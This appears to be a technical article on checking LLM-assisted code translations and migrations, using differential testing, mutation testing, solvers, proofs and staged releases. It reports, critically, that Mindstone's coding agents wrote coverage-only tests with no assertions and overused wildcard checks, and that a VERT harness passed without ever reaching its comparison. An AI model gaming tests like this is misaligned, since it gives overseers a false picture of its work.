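An LLM-based assistant sorted the differences into defects. An author labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in that sample but differed twice on whether to count a case. Hassnain also confirmed every counted defect in the Rust source, so the total depends less on the assistant than it might seem.

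### How much a clean result is worth

Two programs that produce the same output on every test may still differ on other inputs. Hassnain used mutation testing to estimate this risk, and the last column of the table shows the results.

For C2SaferRust, the tests caught 20% of 1,892 planted faults. One of the four tools showed no defect, but that is weak reassurance when the tests miss four out of five planted faults. For PtrTrans, the tests caught 91%, but of only 64 planted faults in one library. Because the tests miss some faults, the count of 160 is a minimum.

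Planted faults only roughly resemble real ones. A changed operator closely resembles an inverted condition, but it is less like a forgotten argument or a misread date. Still, by planting a few dozen faults, a team can find out with little effort that its inputs never reach half the program.

Hassnain makes four recommendations to the developers of translation systems:

- Compare every output with the original's, on held-out inputs.
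- If the check uses a verifier, make sure that it reaches the comparison.
- Release exactly the code that the check accepted.
- Report how they tested the check itself.

A team with a single migration can use the same advice. The first point matters most when an agent has repaired the translation until its tests passed, because those tests are no longer an independent check of the translation.

### Varying the source program

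Testers can also vary the program that the model translates. Renaming variables or adding an unused line doesn't change what a program does, so the model should translate the altered copy as well as the original. Kaizen tests this on scientific programs translated from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, to OpenMP, a standard for running C, C++ and Fortran code in parallel on many kinds of hardware.

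Kaizen first makes variants of the CUDA program using 15 kinds of edit that shouldn't change its behaviour. It adds loops that never run, renames variables, and inserts comments that may contradict the code. It discards any variant that fails the developers' tests. A model then translates the kernel, the part that does the heavy computation, and Kaizen inserts the translation into an otherwise human-written OpenMP program. It runs the CUDA and OpenMP versions on the same fuzzed inputs and compares their outputs, using the application's own tolerance where there is one.

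Ludwig and colleagues tested 1,583 variants of 16 applications, fuzzing each one for about two and a half hours. The table shows some of the results for one of their three models, a version of CodeLlama fine-tuned for this task.

| Application | Variants that compiled (%) | Variants that matched the CUDA on every input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross product | 100 | 100 |
| Adding embedding vectors | 98 | 100 |
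| Background subtraction for images | 97 | 91 |
| Map interpolation | 99 | 47 |
| Winograd convolution | 94 | 0 |
| Reversing an array | 99 | 0 |
| Neuron simulation | 100 | 0 |

The two columns use different sets of variants, so small gaps between them mean little. But the contrast between the top and bottom rows is clear, and the compile rate does not predict it.

The neuron simulation shows how tests can miss such a fault. After a neuron fires, it cannot fire again for a short time, and the line `ref_time -= dt` counts that time down at each step. Kaizen had added two unused variables just above this line. Removing them was harmless, but the model also removed the countdown. The translation still matched the original on three of the developers' own inputs, the largest with 500,000 neurons and 50 steps. Fuzzing found a difference with only 1,280 neurons and one step.

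On that input, the first neuron's value to three decimal places was 0.000 in one version and 0.001 in the other. The application's tolerance was also 0.001. A tolerance of 0.002 would have hidden the fault on that input.

Other faults depended on the size of the data. In one translation, a loop ran to 128, the number of threads in a group, instead of 768, the width of the data, so the last 640 columns stayed empty. In the Winograd program, two coordinates that should have been independent came from the same formula, so the program filled only the diagonal of its output. None of the six kinds of semantic fault in the study appeared on the inputs that came with the applications.

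The zeros need careful interpretation. Results for hundreds of variants of one program are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the program may fail on all of them. For three applications, including the neuron simulation, the original CUDA also failed on some inputs where the translation passed. A translation has to match the original on every input to count as correct, so some zeros may partly reflect faults in the CUDA. The models are also small and old. One of the three models produced no code that compiled for 14 of the 16 applications. When the models translated 47 whole programs instead of kernels, the best model got seven right.

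### Letting an agent choose the tests

Comparing functions across two languages usually takes a lot of custom code, because a Go value, for example, has to be converted to an equivalent Rust value before both functions can receive it. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) instead has a coding agent write the tests in both languages.

The system first runs six analysers, which look for differences between a function and its translation in control flow, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling and intended purpose. A coding agent then reads their reports, writes and runs tests to confirm or refute their findings, and tries to repair any fault. A final agent uses the reports and test results to decide whether the two functions are equivalent. In the main experiment, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a verdict took about five minutes and cost $1.22.

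The researchers ran it on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects that earlier, mostly test-based tools had already checked. It gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 71.6% for the earlier tools. When both gave a verdict, they agreed 72.8% of the time. Two of the researchers then examined 145 of the disagreements by hand.

| Source of the earlier verdicts | Languages | Agreement (%) | Examined disagreements where MatchFixAgent was right (%) |
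|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Go to Rust | 63.7 | 84.1 |
| AlphaTrans | Java to Python | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Skel | Python to JavaScript | 79.3 | 53.5 |
| RustRepoTrans | C, Java and Python to Rust | 80.2 | 12.5 |
| All | | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The earlier tools were wrong in 88 of the 145 cases, and their tests were inadequate in 42 of these. One Go function measured text in characters, while its Rust translation measured it in bytes. The two measurements are equal for plain English text, which was all the project's tests used, so Oxidizer accepted the translation. MatchFixAgent's agent tried other characters and found the difference.

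MatchFixAgent was wrong in the other 57. In 30, the model had made something up. In seven, it had found a real difference, but on an input that could never occur, such as a table with a single entry numbered 1, which the program's public functions cannot produce. False alarms from impossible inputs are a general problem when a team tests single functions, because the rest of the program may guarantee things that the function does not check.

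The overall 60.7% depends on how many cases came from each source. The researchers took up to ten disagreements per project rather than a random sample, and they were judging their own system. The 12.5% for RustRepoTrans suggests the figure may be lower on harder code, since the translations in RustRepoTrans are human-written and come from larger projects. When the system and the earlier tools agreed, they were usually right. The researchers checked 110 such cases and found four mistakes.

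The control-flow analyser uses a shortcut that can miss inverted conditions. To save money, it first compares simplified diagrams of the two functions, which show where there is a conditional or a loop and how they connect. If the diagrams are at least 70% similar, it reports the functions as equivalent without calling the model. Changing `<` to `>=` does not change the diagram, so the other analysers or the agent's tests would have to catch the fault.

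### Porting Ladybird's JavaScript engine

Ladybird is an independent web browser written mainly in C++. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, announced that part of its JavaScript engine had been ported to Rust. This part reads JavaScript, builds a syntax tree (a structured form of the program), and turns it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), Kling describes directing Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts. The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand.

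Kling required the Rust version to produce the same output as the C++ version, byte for byte. This ruled out tidying the code during the port, and the Rust version even copies how the C++ assigns registers, the slots that hold temporary values. Kling ran the Rust version on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. It failed no test that the C++ version passed.

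Kling made exact comparison possible by first changing the C++ original, which had numbered some variables in an order that varied from run to run. According to the project's change log, mirrored by remotebranch.eu (2026), he made it sort names alphabetically and always take the lowest-numbered free register. The two versions could then be compared without rules for ignoring differences.

Ladybird (2026) announced a mode that ran both versions on every script and compared their output. The engine wrote out each version's syntax tree and bytecode as text, and a 44-line file by Kling compared the texts. If they differed, it printed both and stopped the program. Kling browsed the web in this mode, so the comparison covered real pages as well as the test suites.

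On 1 March, a week after the announcement, Kling noted in the log at remotebranch.eu (2026) that the comparison had covered only code at the top level of a script. The engine compiles a function's body later, when the function is first called, and nothing compared the results of that step. Most JavaScript is inside functions, so the earlier browsing had probably checked much less than it seemed to. The test suites did run functions, which makes the gap less serious, and Kling extended the comparison the same day.

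Another early fault was outside the compared output. The Rust code held references that the engine's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, could not detect. If the collector ran at the wrong moment, it could free data that was still in use and cause a crash later, even if the bytecode was correct. Kling fixed this on 25 February.

In March, Ladybird reported deleting the old version, about 20,000 lines of C++, and only then began removing the code that had kept the two versions compatible. Kling also removed the comparison, because the comparison had already validated the Rust version extensively. This order kept the comparison exact for as long as the team needed it, but only ordinary tests check later changes to the Rust code. In April, a contributor fixed a crash in the Rust code that converts text to numbers. The code cut the text after the second byte, even when that was in the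 middle of a character. The log at remotebranch.eu (2026) does not show whether the port introduced this fault, but few web pages would have triggered it.

Ladybird is a favourable case for this kind of comparison because its translated code takes text and returns bytecode, with few other effects, and it had tens of thousands of tests before the translation began. Business applications rarely have either advantage.

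### Side effects, intended changes and old bugs

If a program charges a credit card, running both the original and the translation charges the card twice. A team therefore has to replace the payment service with a stand-in that records each request, and then compare the recordings. Each program also needs its own copy of the database. A shadow run, which sends real requests to both versions, has the same problem on a larger scale.

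In the startup with the repeated identifiers, side effects and normalisation can combine to hide the fault. Each new record has a random identifier, so any comparison has to ignore its exact value. If the script also restarts both programs before every test, each program creates only one subscription and the results match.

Many migrations also change some behaviour on purpose, and the comparison reports each intended change as a fault. Ibrahimzada and colleagues describe a C function that returns a copy of a piece of text, while its Rust translation returns a reference that the caller cannot modify. MatchFixAgent flagged this difference, although it would not matter to a developer. The usual remedy is a list of exceptions, which should be as narrow as possible. Ignoring the wording of one error message is safe enough, but ignoring all error responses would also hide an access rule that refuses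 the wrong people.

Bugs in the original are harder to deal with. In one library, Hassnain had to count correct Rust as a defect because it didn't reproduce the original's bug. An automatic repair loop with the same oracle would have put the bug back.

Comparing the outputs of the two versions can't reveal a bug they share. On 8 March, a Ladybird contributor fixed a mistake that made Volkswagen's German website go blank shortly after it loaded. The mistake came from an older change to the C++ version, and the port had to reproduce it because it had to match the C++ exactly.

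## Proving that two programs agree

Testing two programs, even on many inputs, only samples their behaviour, but a solver can rule out a difference on every input. A tool writes both programs as formulas, and the solver searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it finds one, a developer can run this counterexample to reproduce the fault. If it proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent, provided the formulas describe them accurately.

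### The access rule as a formula

The translated `refuse` should always return the opposite of the original `allow`, so an input exposes a fault if both return the same value. These lines make Z3, a widely used solver, search for such an input:

```python
from z3 import *

admin, has_link = Bools("admin has_link")
expires_at, now = Ints("expires_at now")

allow  = Or(admin, And(has_link, expires_at >= now))
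refuse = And(Not(admin), Or(Not(has_link), expires_at >= now))   # faulty

solve(allow == refuse)
```

One possible answer is:

```text
admin = False, has_link = True, expires_at = 200, now = 100
```

This is a non-administrator with a valid link, whom the translation wrongly refuses. The solver may return other dates, because both formulas reduce to `expires_at >= now` for any non-administrator with a link.

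With the correct `<` in `refuse`, a solution would need `expires_at >= now` and `expires_at < now` to be both true or both false. That is impossible, so Z3 reports that there is no solution, which proves the translation correct for every pair of dates. If the translator wrote `<=`, the only solutions have equal dates, so Z3 has to return this boundary case. Random testing needed about 60,000 attempts for a 50% chance of finding it.

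The proof covers only the values that the formula allows. `Ints` declares the variables as whole numbers, so the proof does not cover a link with no expiry date, the case that broke the same derivation in JavaScript.

### Running a program on symbols

Most programs are too long to turn into formulas by hand. Symbolic execution does it by running the program on symbols instead of actual values. At each branch it follows both paths and records the condition for taking each one. The original access rule has four paths:

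```text
admin                                    allowed
not admin, no link                       refused
not admin, link, expires_at >= now       allowed
not admin, link, expires_at <  now       refused
```

The faulty translation has the same four paths, but the results of the last two are swapped. Each independent `if` statement doubles the number of paths, so a program with 20 of them has about a million.

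Bounded model checking instead turns the whole program into one formula. A formula can't contain a loop, so the tool copies the loop's body a fixed number of times and ignores any execution that needs more passes. A checker that allows only one pass would miss the fault in the loop that four models mistranslated from Java into Python. The loop's body subtracts `j` from `count`, and the two versions first differ when `count` is 2 and the Python loop makes a second pass. An unwind check guards against such misses by making the proof fail if any execution could go past the limit.

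Pointers and library calls also make the proof harder. If a program writes through a pointer that could refer to any of several objects, the formula has to allow for each of them changing. For a library call, the tool needs the library's code or a description of what the call does, or else it has to treat the result as unknown.

A proof must also describe the behaviour of both programs in the same terms. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) point out in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* that the existing formal definitions of C and Rust use different ones. The usual solution is to compile both programs to the same lower-level language and compare the compiled versions.

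### Loops and the limits of a bounded check

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, combined random testing with bounded model checking to translate C, C++ and Go into Rust. Their system compiles the original to WebAssembly and converts that into Rust by fixed rules. The resulting copy should behave like the original but is almost unreadable, so it serves only as the oracle. A language model writes a readable version, which then goes through three checks against the copy, each limited to 120 seconds:

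1. A tool called bolero runs both versions on random inputs.
2. Kani, a model checker for Rust, compares them for a limited number of loop passes.
3. Kani repeats the comparison with unwind checks. A pass means that the two versions agree on every input the test code can generate.

If a check fails, the model tries again with the counterexamples in its prompt, up to 20 times. With Claude 2, a model from 2023, the results were:

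| Original language | Programs | Compiled | Passed random tests | Passed bounded check | Passed full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 569 | 539 | 295 | 233 | 19 |
| C | 520 | 339 | 209 | 193 | 15 |
| Go | 341 | 317 | 195 | 159 | 9 |

Few programs passed the full check, mainly because of loops. At least 86% of the programs that Kani failed to verify looped over an input. The team also tried 14 C programs that rely on pointers, and only two passed the bounded check. The researchers attempted proofs by hand for five of the others, using a different verifier, and completed three. One 15-line function that reads an integer from text needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

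### A proof that compared nothing

The bounded-check results are weaker than they look. Of the 48 defective VERT functions in Hassnain's re-test, 21 had passed the bounded check according to VERT's own records. In all 21, Kani never reached the line that compares the two programs. In outline, with invented names, the released test code did this:

```rust
let new = translation(12);            // always runs on 12
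let n = zero_or_one();                // a symbol that stands for 0 or 1
assert!(copy_of_original(n) == new);  // Kani never gets here
```

Kani reported success because it never reached the assertion on the last line. The loop limit may explain why. A translation that loops twelve times can exceed the limit, and with unwind checks off, Kani ignores everything after that point. If Kani had reached the assertion, it would have compared results for different inputs and rejected many correct translations.

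The function for hexagonal numbers, mentioned earlier, is one of the 21:

```c
return n * (2 * n - 1);                       // original
```

```rust
for i in 1..=n { result += i * 2 - 1; }       // translation
```

The two programs give the same result when `n` is 0 or 1. They first differ when `n` is 2, where the C gives 6 and the Rust gives 4. So testing over that range would have missed the fault even if the test code had passed the same `n` to both programs.

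VERT's random testing didn't provide a second check, because the released bolero command only replays saved inputs, and just two of the 506 benchmark programs come with any. VERT's records don't show whether the original experiments ran bolero the same way.

None of the 90 bounded passes in VERT's records reached the comparison. A developer can check for this by replacing the comparison with an assertion that is always false. If the verifier still reports success, it isn't reaching that line, so its original result doesn't show that the two programs agree.

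### Checking one function at a time

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution to compare C functions with their translations, one function at a time. An engine called KLEE runs both versions on symbolic arguments. When either version calls an outside function, the tool replaces the result with a new symbol, so it can check a function even if the rest of the translation doesn't compile.

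RustAssure compares the results without a solver, by representing each one as a graph and counting the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. Zero edits count as a match. This method is simpler to build but can cause false alarms, because expressions that are always equal, such as `x + x` and `2 * x`, can have different graphs.

The researchers tested the system on 176 functions from five C projects. GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 89.8% of the functions, and 72% of the output values matched. KLEE reached 73% to 91% of the Rust instructions, depending on the project, so a match does not always prove that the programs agree on every input.

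One of the faults it found was a wrong condition in libcsv:

```c
if (p) p->blk_size = size;                       // if the parser exists
```

```rust
if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }        // if the old size isn't zero
```

An ordinary test would miss this if the parser started with a non-zero size. Symbolic execution exposes it because the Rust result depends on an extra condition, `blk_size != 0`.

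Replacing calls with symbols can also hide faults. The libcsv parser reports each field by calling a user-supplied function, or callback, and GPT-4o's translation confused missing and empty fields in this call. Hassnain found that RustAssure's check replaces calls through function pointers with stubs, so it could not detect what the callback received. RustAssure recorded no verdict for this function, so it did not wrongly approve the translation. But Bai and Palit had reviewed the libcsv translations by hand and reported that the tool had missed no bugs.

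### Small programs inside the Linux kernel

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) deals with eBPF programs, which suit a solver much better. These are small extensions that Linux runs inside its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel loads one only if it can establish that the program will finish, which limits the problem with loops.

Heimdall compiles the C original and its Rust translation to eBPF bytecode, runs both symbolically, and has Z3 search for an input `x` that satisfies this condition, slightly simplified:

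```text
safe(x) and (output_C(x) ≠ output_Rust(x) or stored_C(x) ≠ stored_Rust(x))
```

The output includes the return value and any events that the program sends. If there is no solution, the two programs agree on every safe input. Here `safe(x)` means that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that memory the program has not yet written contains zeros. These assumptions let the Rust version count as equivalent even if it handles an error that the C version ignored, but they also mean that the proof does not show what the translation does when a call fails.

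An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 and the verification tool Heimdall produced fully verified translations of 109 out of 115 programs, at an average of about 18 minutes and $3 each. The other six were wholly or partly beyond Heimdall's limits. On a harder set of 51 programs, the same model without Heimdall produced translations that all compiled, but Heimdall could verify only 11 as equivalent to the originals. With Heimdall's feedback, the number rose to 50.

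A counterexample doesn't show which program is wrong, so a model decides whether to repair the Rust or report a bug in the C. Heimdall found nine bugs in the original C programs this way, and the developers have fixed eight. Two of the nine bugs leaked kernel memory addresses, which help attackers.

Heimdall's developers tested their checker on faulty programs, which no other team in Hassnain's survey had reported doing. They made small changes to the bytecode, confirmed with a separate interpreter that 119 of the changes altered behaviour, and found that the checker caught all 119. VERT's released test code would have failed this kind of test. Heimdall's developers also compared its symbolic engine with the real kernel on ten programs, using 200 network packets for each, and found no disagreement. Hassnain could not include Heimdall in the re-test because its programs run inside the kernel,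 so this evidence comes only from its developers.

### Proofs written by models

A proof can cover any number of loop passes if it uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. In the hexagonal-number translation, for example, `result` equals i² after `i` passes. Finding invariants used to take an expert, but models can now often do it.

Kim and colleagues built R2C2, in which agents write such proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. The proofs must show that the Rust program can do only what the C program could also do. Like Hassnain's re-test, R2C2 accepts any Rust behaviour where the C behaviour is undefined.

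The researchers had a model translate 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct for any number of loop iterations, found three that were wrong, and left 30 undecided. With GPT-6.1 Sol, each program took about 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. VERT's full check had succeeded for 15 of 520 C programs. The improvement is large, even though the translations were different and VERT allowed only two minutes per check.

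People don't have to trust the agent, because Rocq rejects invalid proofs, but they still have to trust the statement the agent proves, including R2C2's descriptions of library functions. A mistake in that statement could make a valid proof misleading.

A model can correctly conclude that two programs are equivalent but give a convincing, wrong explanation if nothing checks its argument. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, had Claude Opus 5.5 compare two equivalent programs that draw a fractal. Opus said that two variables matched at the start of every pass through the outer loop. But one program resets them at the end of a pass and the other at the start of the next, so they can briefly differ at that point. When Opus had to write its argument in a machine-checkable format, it gave a correct invariant.

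The researchers tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages, one of which inverts the conditions of `if` statements and loops. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models used its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97%. Models were less reliable at checking themselves and accepted 27 of 411 claims that a solver showed to be false.

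Some recent projects are much larger. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof with human guidance. The main theorem shows that part of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that finish. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to the proof assistant Lean in six weeks.

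These results make machine-checked equivalence proofs practical for small, self-contained C programs, but such proofs are much harder for a framework migration. To prove the ChartMuseum upload code equivalent, a team would need an accurate formula for how Gin trims a header. A wrong formula can make a proof worthless, as happened with Blain's COBOL tool.

A team can still prove the access rule in isolation if the rule is kept in a function that makes no framework calls. The team has to test separately that the new framework calls `refuse` for every request and treats `True` as a refusal.

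## How teams constrain a migration and release it in stages

Most teams cannot prove that a whole migration is correct, so they restrict the work. The restrictions give the model fewer chances to change the program's behaviour and help the team find and undo the changes it does make. Most accounts of these restrictions come from companies describing their own projects, and some of those companies sell the tools they used.

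### Recording the original at its boundary

Before translating a program, a team needs a record of what it does. The best place to make one is the program's boundary, where data such as requests, responses, database writes and messages to other programs enters or leaves. Internal functions may disappear in a migration, but behavior at the boundary has to stay the same.

Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes a migration built on such records. The company used agents to merge 86 small Go services, about 500,000 lines in all, into one TypeScript program, mostly in April 2026. The old code had no tests, so the agents wrote about 7,500. In outline, one of them looks like this:

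```go
resp, err := request.Send(ctx)               // reaches the Go or the TypeScript version
AssertResponse(resp, err).HasStatus(200)
AssertDBInsert("jobs", "userid", request.UserId, "payload", request.Payload)
```

The test sends a request over the network, so it can run against either version. Some of the faults it exposed were in data field names, where requests used one style (`user_id`) and responses another (`userId`).

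The agents' goal was high coverage, and their first tests reached it by running the code without asserting anything. Mindstone deleted them all and changed the test system so that it recorded every response, database write and outgoing message, and failed any test that left one unchecked. That rule would also reject a test like the one in the Rails upgrade that checked a page's status and ignored its body.

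The agents then overused a setting that lets a test accept any value. Tests need it for times and random identifiers, which change between runs. A script ran the tests twice and compared the recordings. In one service, 57 of the 108 values with this setting were the same both times, so the tests should have checked them.

Mindstone says there were no behavioural regressions at the switch, because every service had passed the same tests as its predecessor. Those tests covered only requests the agents had thought of, so passing them doesn't rule out regressions. Hong and colleagues' study showed that prepared checks can miss a lot. Mindstone's post gives no fault figures from after the switch.

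Records of real use can fill part of this gap. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes moving Python programs to a packaging system in which each program lists the libraries it needs. The source code alone gives a misleading list, because some imports never run and some libraries load in ways that a search of the code can't find. The team therefore compared the code with logs of what each program had loaded in production. The team considers the logs essential but did not measure how the migration would have gone without them.

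### Planting faults before the translation exists

A record of the original program's behavior helps only if its inputs cover the conditions that a translator might get wrong. A team can check this before translating by planting faults in the original code and seeing whether the tests catch them. Planting faults in the translation is less reliable because a planted change may repair a real fault.

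The table shows four planted faults in the original access rule, `admin or (has_link and expires_at >= now)`. The two-test suite, which reached full coverage earlier, tests an administrator and a stranger without a link. The four-test suite satisfies MC/DC.

| Change to the original | Two tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | caught | caught |
| `and` becomes `or` | caught | caught |
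| `>=` becomes `<` | missed | caught |
| `>=` becomes `>` | missed | missed |

Each miss points to a test that the team should add before anyone starts translating.

Meta has automated this kind of check for privacy faults. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe the process:

1. An engineer supplies an example of the problem, such as a past privacy bug.
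2. A model rewrites a class so that it contains a similar bug.
3. The system keeps the faulty class only if it builds and passes all the existing tests.
4. A model discards versions that behave the same as the original.
5. A model writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the faulty version.

In late 2024 the system went through 10,795 classes and planted 4,660 faults that it judged to be real and that no existing test caught. It then produced 571 new tests, 277 of which added no line coverage, so a team that chose tests by coverage would have discarded almost half. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed.

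The new tests caught only about 15% of the planted faults, by the paper's estimate. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, is now old. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports catching about 89%, but it used small benchmark programs and did not first remove the faults that existing tests could catch.

Comments caused problems here too. Of 381 sampled planted changes, 93 only added a misleading comment, such as one describing a bug that the code did not contain. The model that looked for harmless changes recognised 47% of these 93. When the researchers also removed the added comments and automatically discarded identical copies, the combined check recognised 96%.

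These tests have to pass on the current code, so they suit an original better than a translation. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes generating tests that are meant to fail on a proposed change, to expose a bug before it reaches the main code. Change-aware methods produced four times as many candidate catches as ordinary test generation. The main drawback is false alarms, though automatic assessors cut the number of cases people had to review by 70%. In a migration, the equivalent is a test that passes on the original and fails on the translation.

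### Keeping behaviour and bugs unchanged

Mindstone's first rule was to change nothing, including bugs, so that it could treat any difference as a fault. The owner of the programming site Code With Andrea followed a similar rule when moving more than 400 pages from a site generator written in Swift to Astro, a framework for building websites. The owner, who sells a toolkit based on the same way of working, first wrote a "migration contract" listing the addresses, redirects, page descriptions, images and forms to preserve. A redesign had to wait until the new site was working.

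The contract also listed exceptions. The owner left out old code for sponsorship and payment experiments because it was no longer in use. One link on a course page had a label that did not match its destination. The owner decided how to handle it, because an agent told to preserve everything would have kept the mistake, and an agent free to correct mistakes might have changed something that users relied on.

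A team can change a program's design while keeping its behaviour fixed. In *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring*, Wakim describes how Datadog, a monitoring company, replaced the database behind a service that directs customers' data. The team designed new tables by hand but kept the interface between the storage code and the rest of the program. Claude and Cursor then rewrote one method at a time, using the old code, the new table design and a failing test.

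Larger requests gave worse results, including calls to interfaces that did not exist. Even with small requests, the models wrote database queries that were correct but slow, and engineers had to provide faster patterns. The existing tests checked only behaviour, so they did not expose the slow queries.

### Using rules where a rule is enough

Some changes don't need a model at all. A script can translate the access rule by copying the original expression and putting `not ( … )` around it:

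```python
def refuse(admin, has_link, expires_at, now):
    return not (admin or (has_link and expires_at >= now))
```

No one has to remember to reverse the comparison, but a rule must still distinguish cases that look alike. For example, a script that rewrote every `.append(` for pandas 2.0 would break code that uses ordinary Python lists, which still have an `append` method.

When Bloomberg moved C++ projects to the build tool CMake, it divided the work between rules and a language model. The model read each old build file and extracted its contents into a fixed structure. A program checked the structure, and templates generated the new file. If the new file was wrong, the team could correct the extraction or the template, and a corrected template fixed every project that used it. For 1,877 projects with the most uniform build files, a converter did the whole job without a model.

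Corchero and colleagues let the model do more of the writing as models improved, but none of the checking. Google does use models to check one kind of code. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (2026) reports that tests which run the code were fragile, insufficient and too expensive for complex internal models, so the team has other language models judge the translated code against checklists. Such a judge can notice a missing component, but it is a poor substitute for running the code when the fault is an inverted attention mask, because the component is present and looks right.

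Rule-based scripts can also introduce errors. The Astro migration used a conversion script that stopped with an error at any unfamiliar placeholder, to avoid silently dropping content. But the script also replaced braces in code samples with their numeric codes, so `setState(() {})` appeared on several published pages as `setState(() &#123;&#125;)`. The site built without errors. Unlike a model, which might have made this mistake on some pages and not others, the script made it wherever the same pattern occurred. Correcting the rule fixed all the pages.

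### Small commits and diffs of moved code

Small commits are easier to review, and easier to undo if they're wrong. The Astro migration took about 80 pull requests, and its owner usually ran no more than two agents at once to keep up with the reviewing.

Moved code should have a commit to itself. After the outage caused by a changed `break`, sketch.dev proposed diffs that mark edits inside moved code. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, can already do much of this. Schöler, in *Git diff*, recommends this command:

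```sh
git diff --color-moved=dimmed-zebra
```

It dims lines that moved without changing and leaves the others in their usual colours. In the sketch.dev example, the `if` and the logging line would fade, and `break` and `continue` would stand out.

The colours help only if reviewers see them, and many reviewers read changes on a website. *Investigate "zebra" diff highlighting* is a request to add the feature to the review pages of GitLab, a code-hosting service. The method suits reorganised code and some library upgrades, but not a translation from C to Rust.

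### Asana's test migration and the savings claimed for it

The project-management software company Asana used OpenAI's Codex to remove Enzyme, an old library for testing web pages. According to Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026), up to four agents worked from a five-sentence prompt. The work took a week and a half of engineering time and cost about $12,000 in model use and infrastructure. An engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every change, according to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026). OpenAI sells Codex, and Asana discloses in its post that the two companies are partners.

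Both accounts compare the $12,000 with about $6 million for doing the work by hand. Asana's *We zijn in 2 weken van Enzyme overgestapt*, a Dutch version of the post, assumes three engineers working full-time for five years. The English post gives the same total, but for a wider job that includes improving test coverage and removing other old code.

A manager at Asana gave Gergely a third explanation, which he reported in *The Pulse*, part of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. The team had estimated the time to convert one file by hand, multiplied it by the 3,000 or more files that remained, added some time for cleanup, and multiplied the total by an engineer's hourly cost. The five years was how long the work would probably have taken as a low priority, and nobody had planned to work on it continuously.

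Gergely considers $6 million an overestimate, partly because people get faster with practice. Airbnb estimated that converting 3,500 similar files by hand would take 1.5 years of one engineer's time, or about $450,000 at $300,000 a year. Gergely still accepts that the two-week migration is credible and that a job of either size would probably not have been done otherwise.

Neither company reports whether the new tests catch as many faults as the old ones, which matters more here than the savings. Enzyme tests check a component's internals, while tests in the new library check what appears on the page, so the agents could not just copy the assertions. Asana considered the migration finished when no Enzyme remained, even if some of the new tests were weak. The team could have planted the same faults in the application before and after the migration and compared the mutation scores, the share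 of faults the tests caught each time. This would have been a fair comparison because the application was not supposed to change.

### Shadow runs

After its tests pass, a team can try the translation on real requests without letting users depend on it. *Tap compare testing for service migration* explains how this works:

1. A proxy, which is a program between the users and the service, passes each request to the old version.
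2. The old version answers, and the user receives that answer.
3. The proxy sends the new version a copy of the request and of the old answer.
4. The new version handles the request, and the system logs any difference between the two answers.

For the access rule, a shadow run would log a difference the first time someone used a valid share link. The old version would still send the document, so the user wouldn't notice that the new one had refused.

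Datadog compared its old and new systems every 30 seconds for weeks before switching. InfoQ's *Reddit Migrates Comment Backend from Python to Go Microservice to Halve Latency* (2025) describes how Reddit also used shadow runs to move its comment backend from Python to Go. Read-only requests were straightforward because reading a comment twice does no harm.

Running the old and new versions side by side causes problems if both write the same data. According to ByteByteGo's *How Reddit Migrated Comments Functionality from Python to Go*, Reddit's database would have rejected the second copy of a comment because every comment needs a unique identifier. Reddit therefore gave the Go version separate copies of its three data stores. Grab's *This Rocket Ain't Stopping*, about a similar move from Rails to Go, describes wrapping the database code in stand-ins so that the new version did not write the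 data a second time.

Separate stores can also end up with different data, because the new version may give a record a different identifier from the one in the user's next request. Reddit also saw false differences when the old version changed a comment between the new version's write and the comparison. But the checks also found a real fault in which some Python services could not read data that the Go version had written.

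A shadow run could also have exposed the repeated identifier that stopped users from subscribing, as long as the new version kept its processes running and its separate database intact between requests.

### Canary releases and feature flags

In a canary release, some real users start to receive the new version's answers. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines this as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation. The team sends a small share of requests to the new version, compares its results with the old version's over the same period, and either increases the share or withdraws the new version.

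Teams have to measure the error rates of the old and new versions separately. Google gives the example of a new version that receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. This adds only one percentage point to the error rate of the whole service, which might look like ordinary variation, but the problem is obvious in the new version's own error rate.

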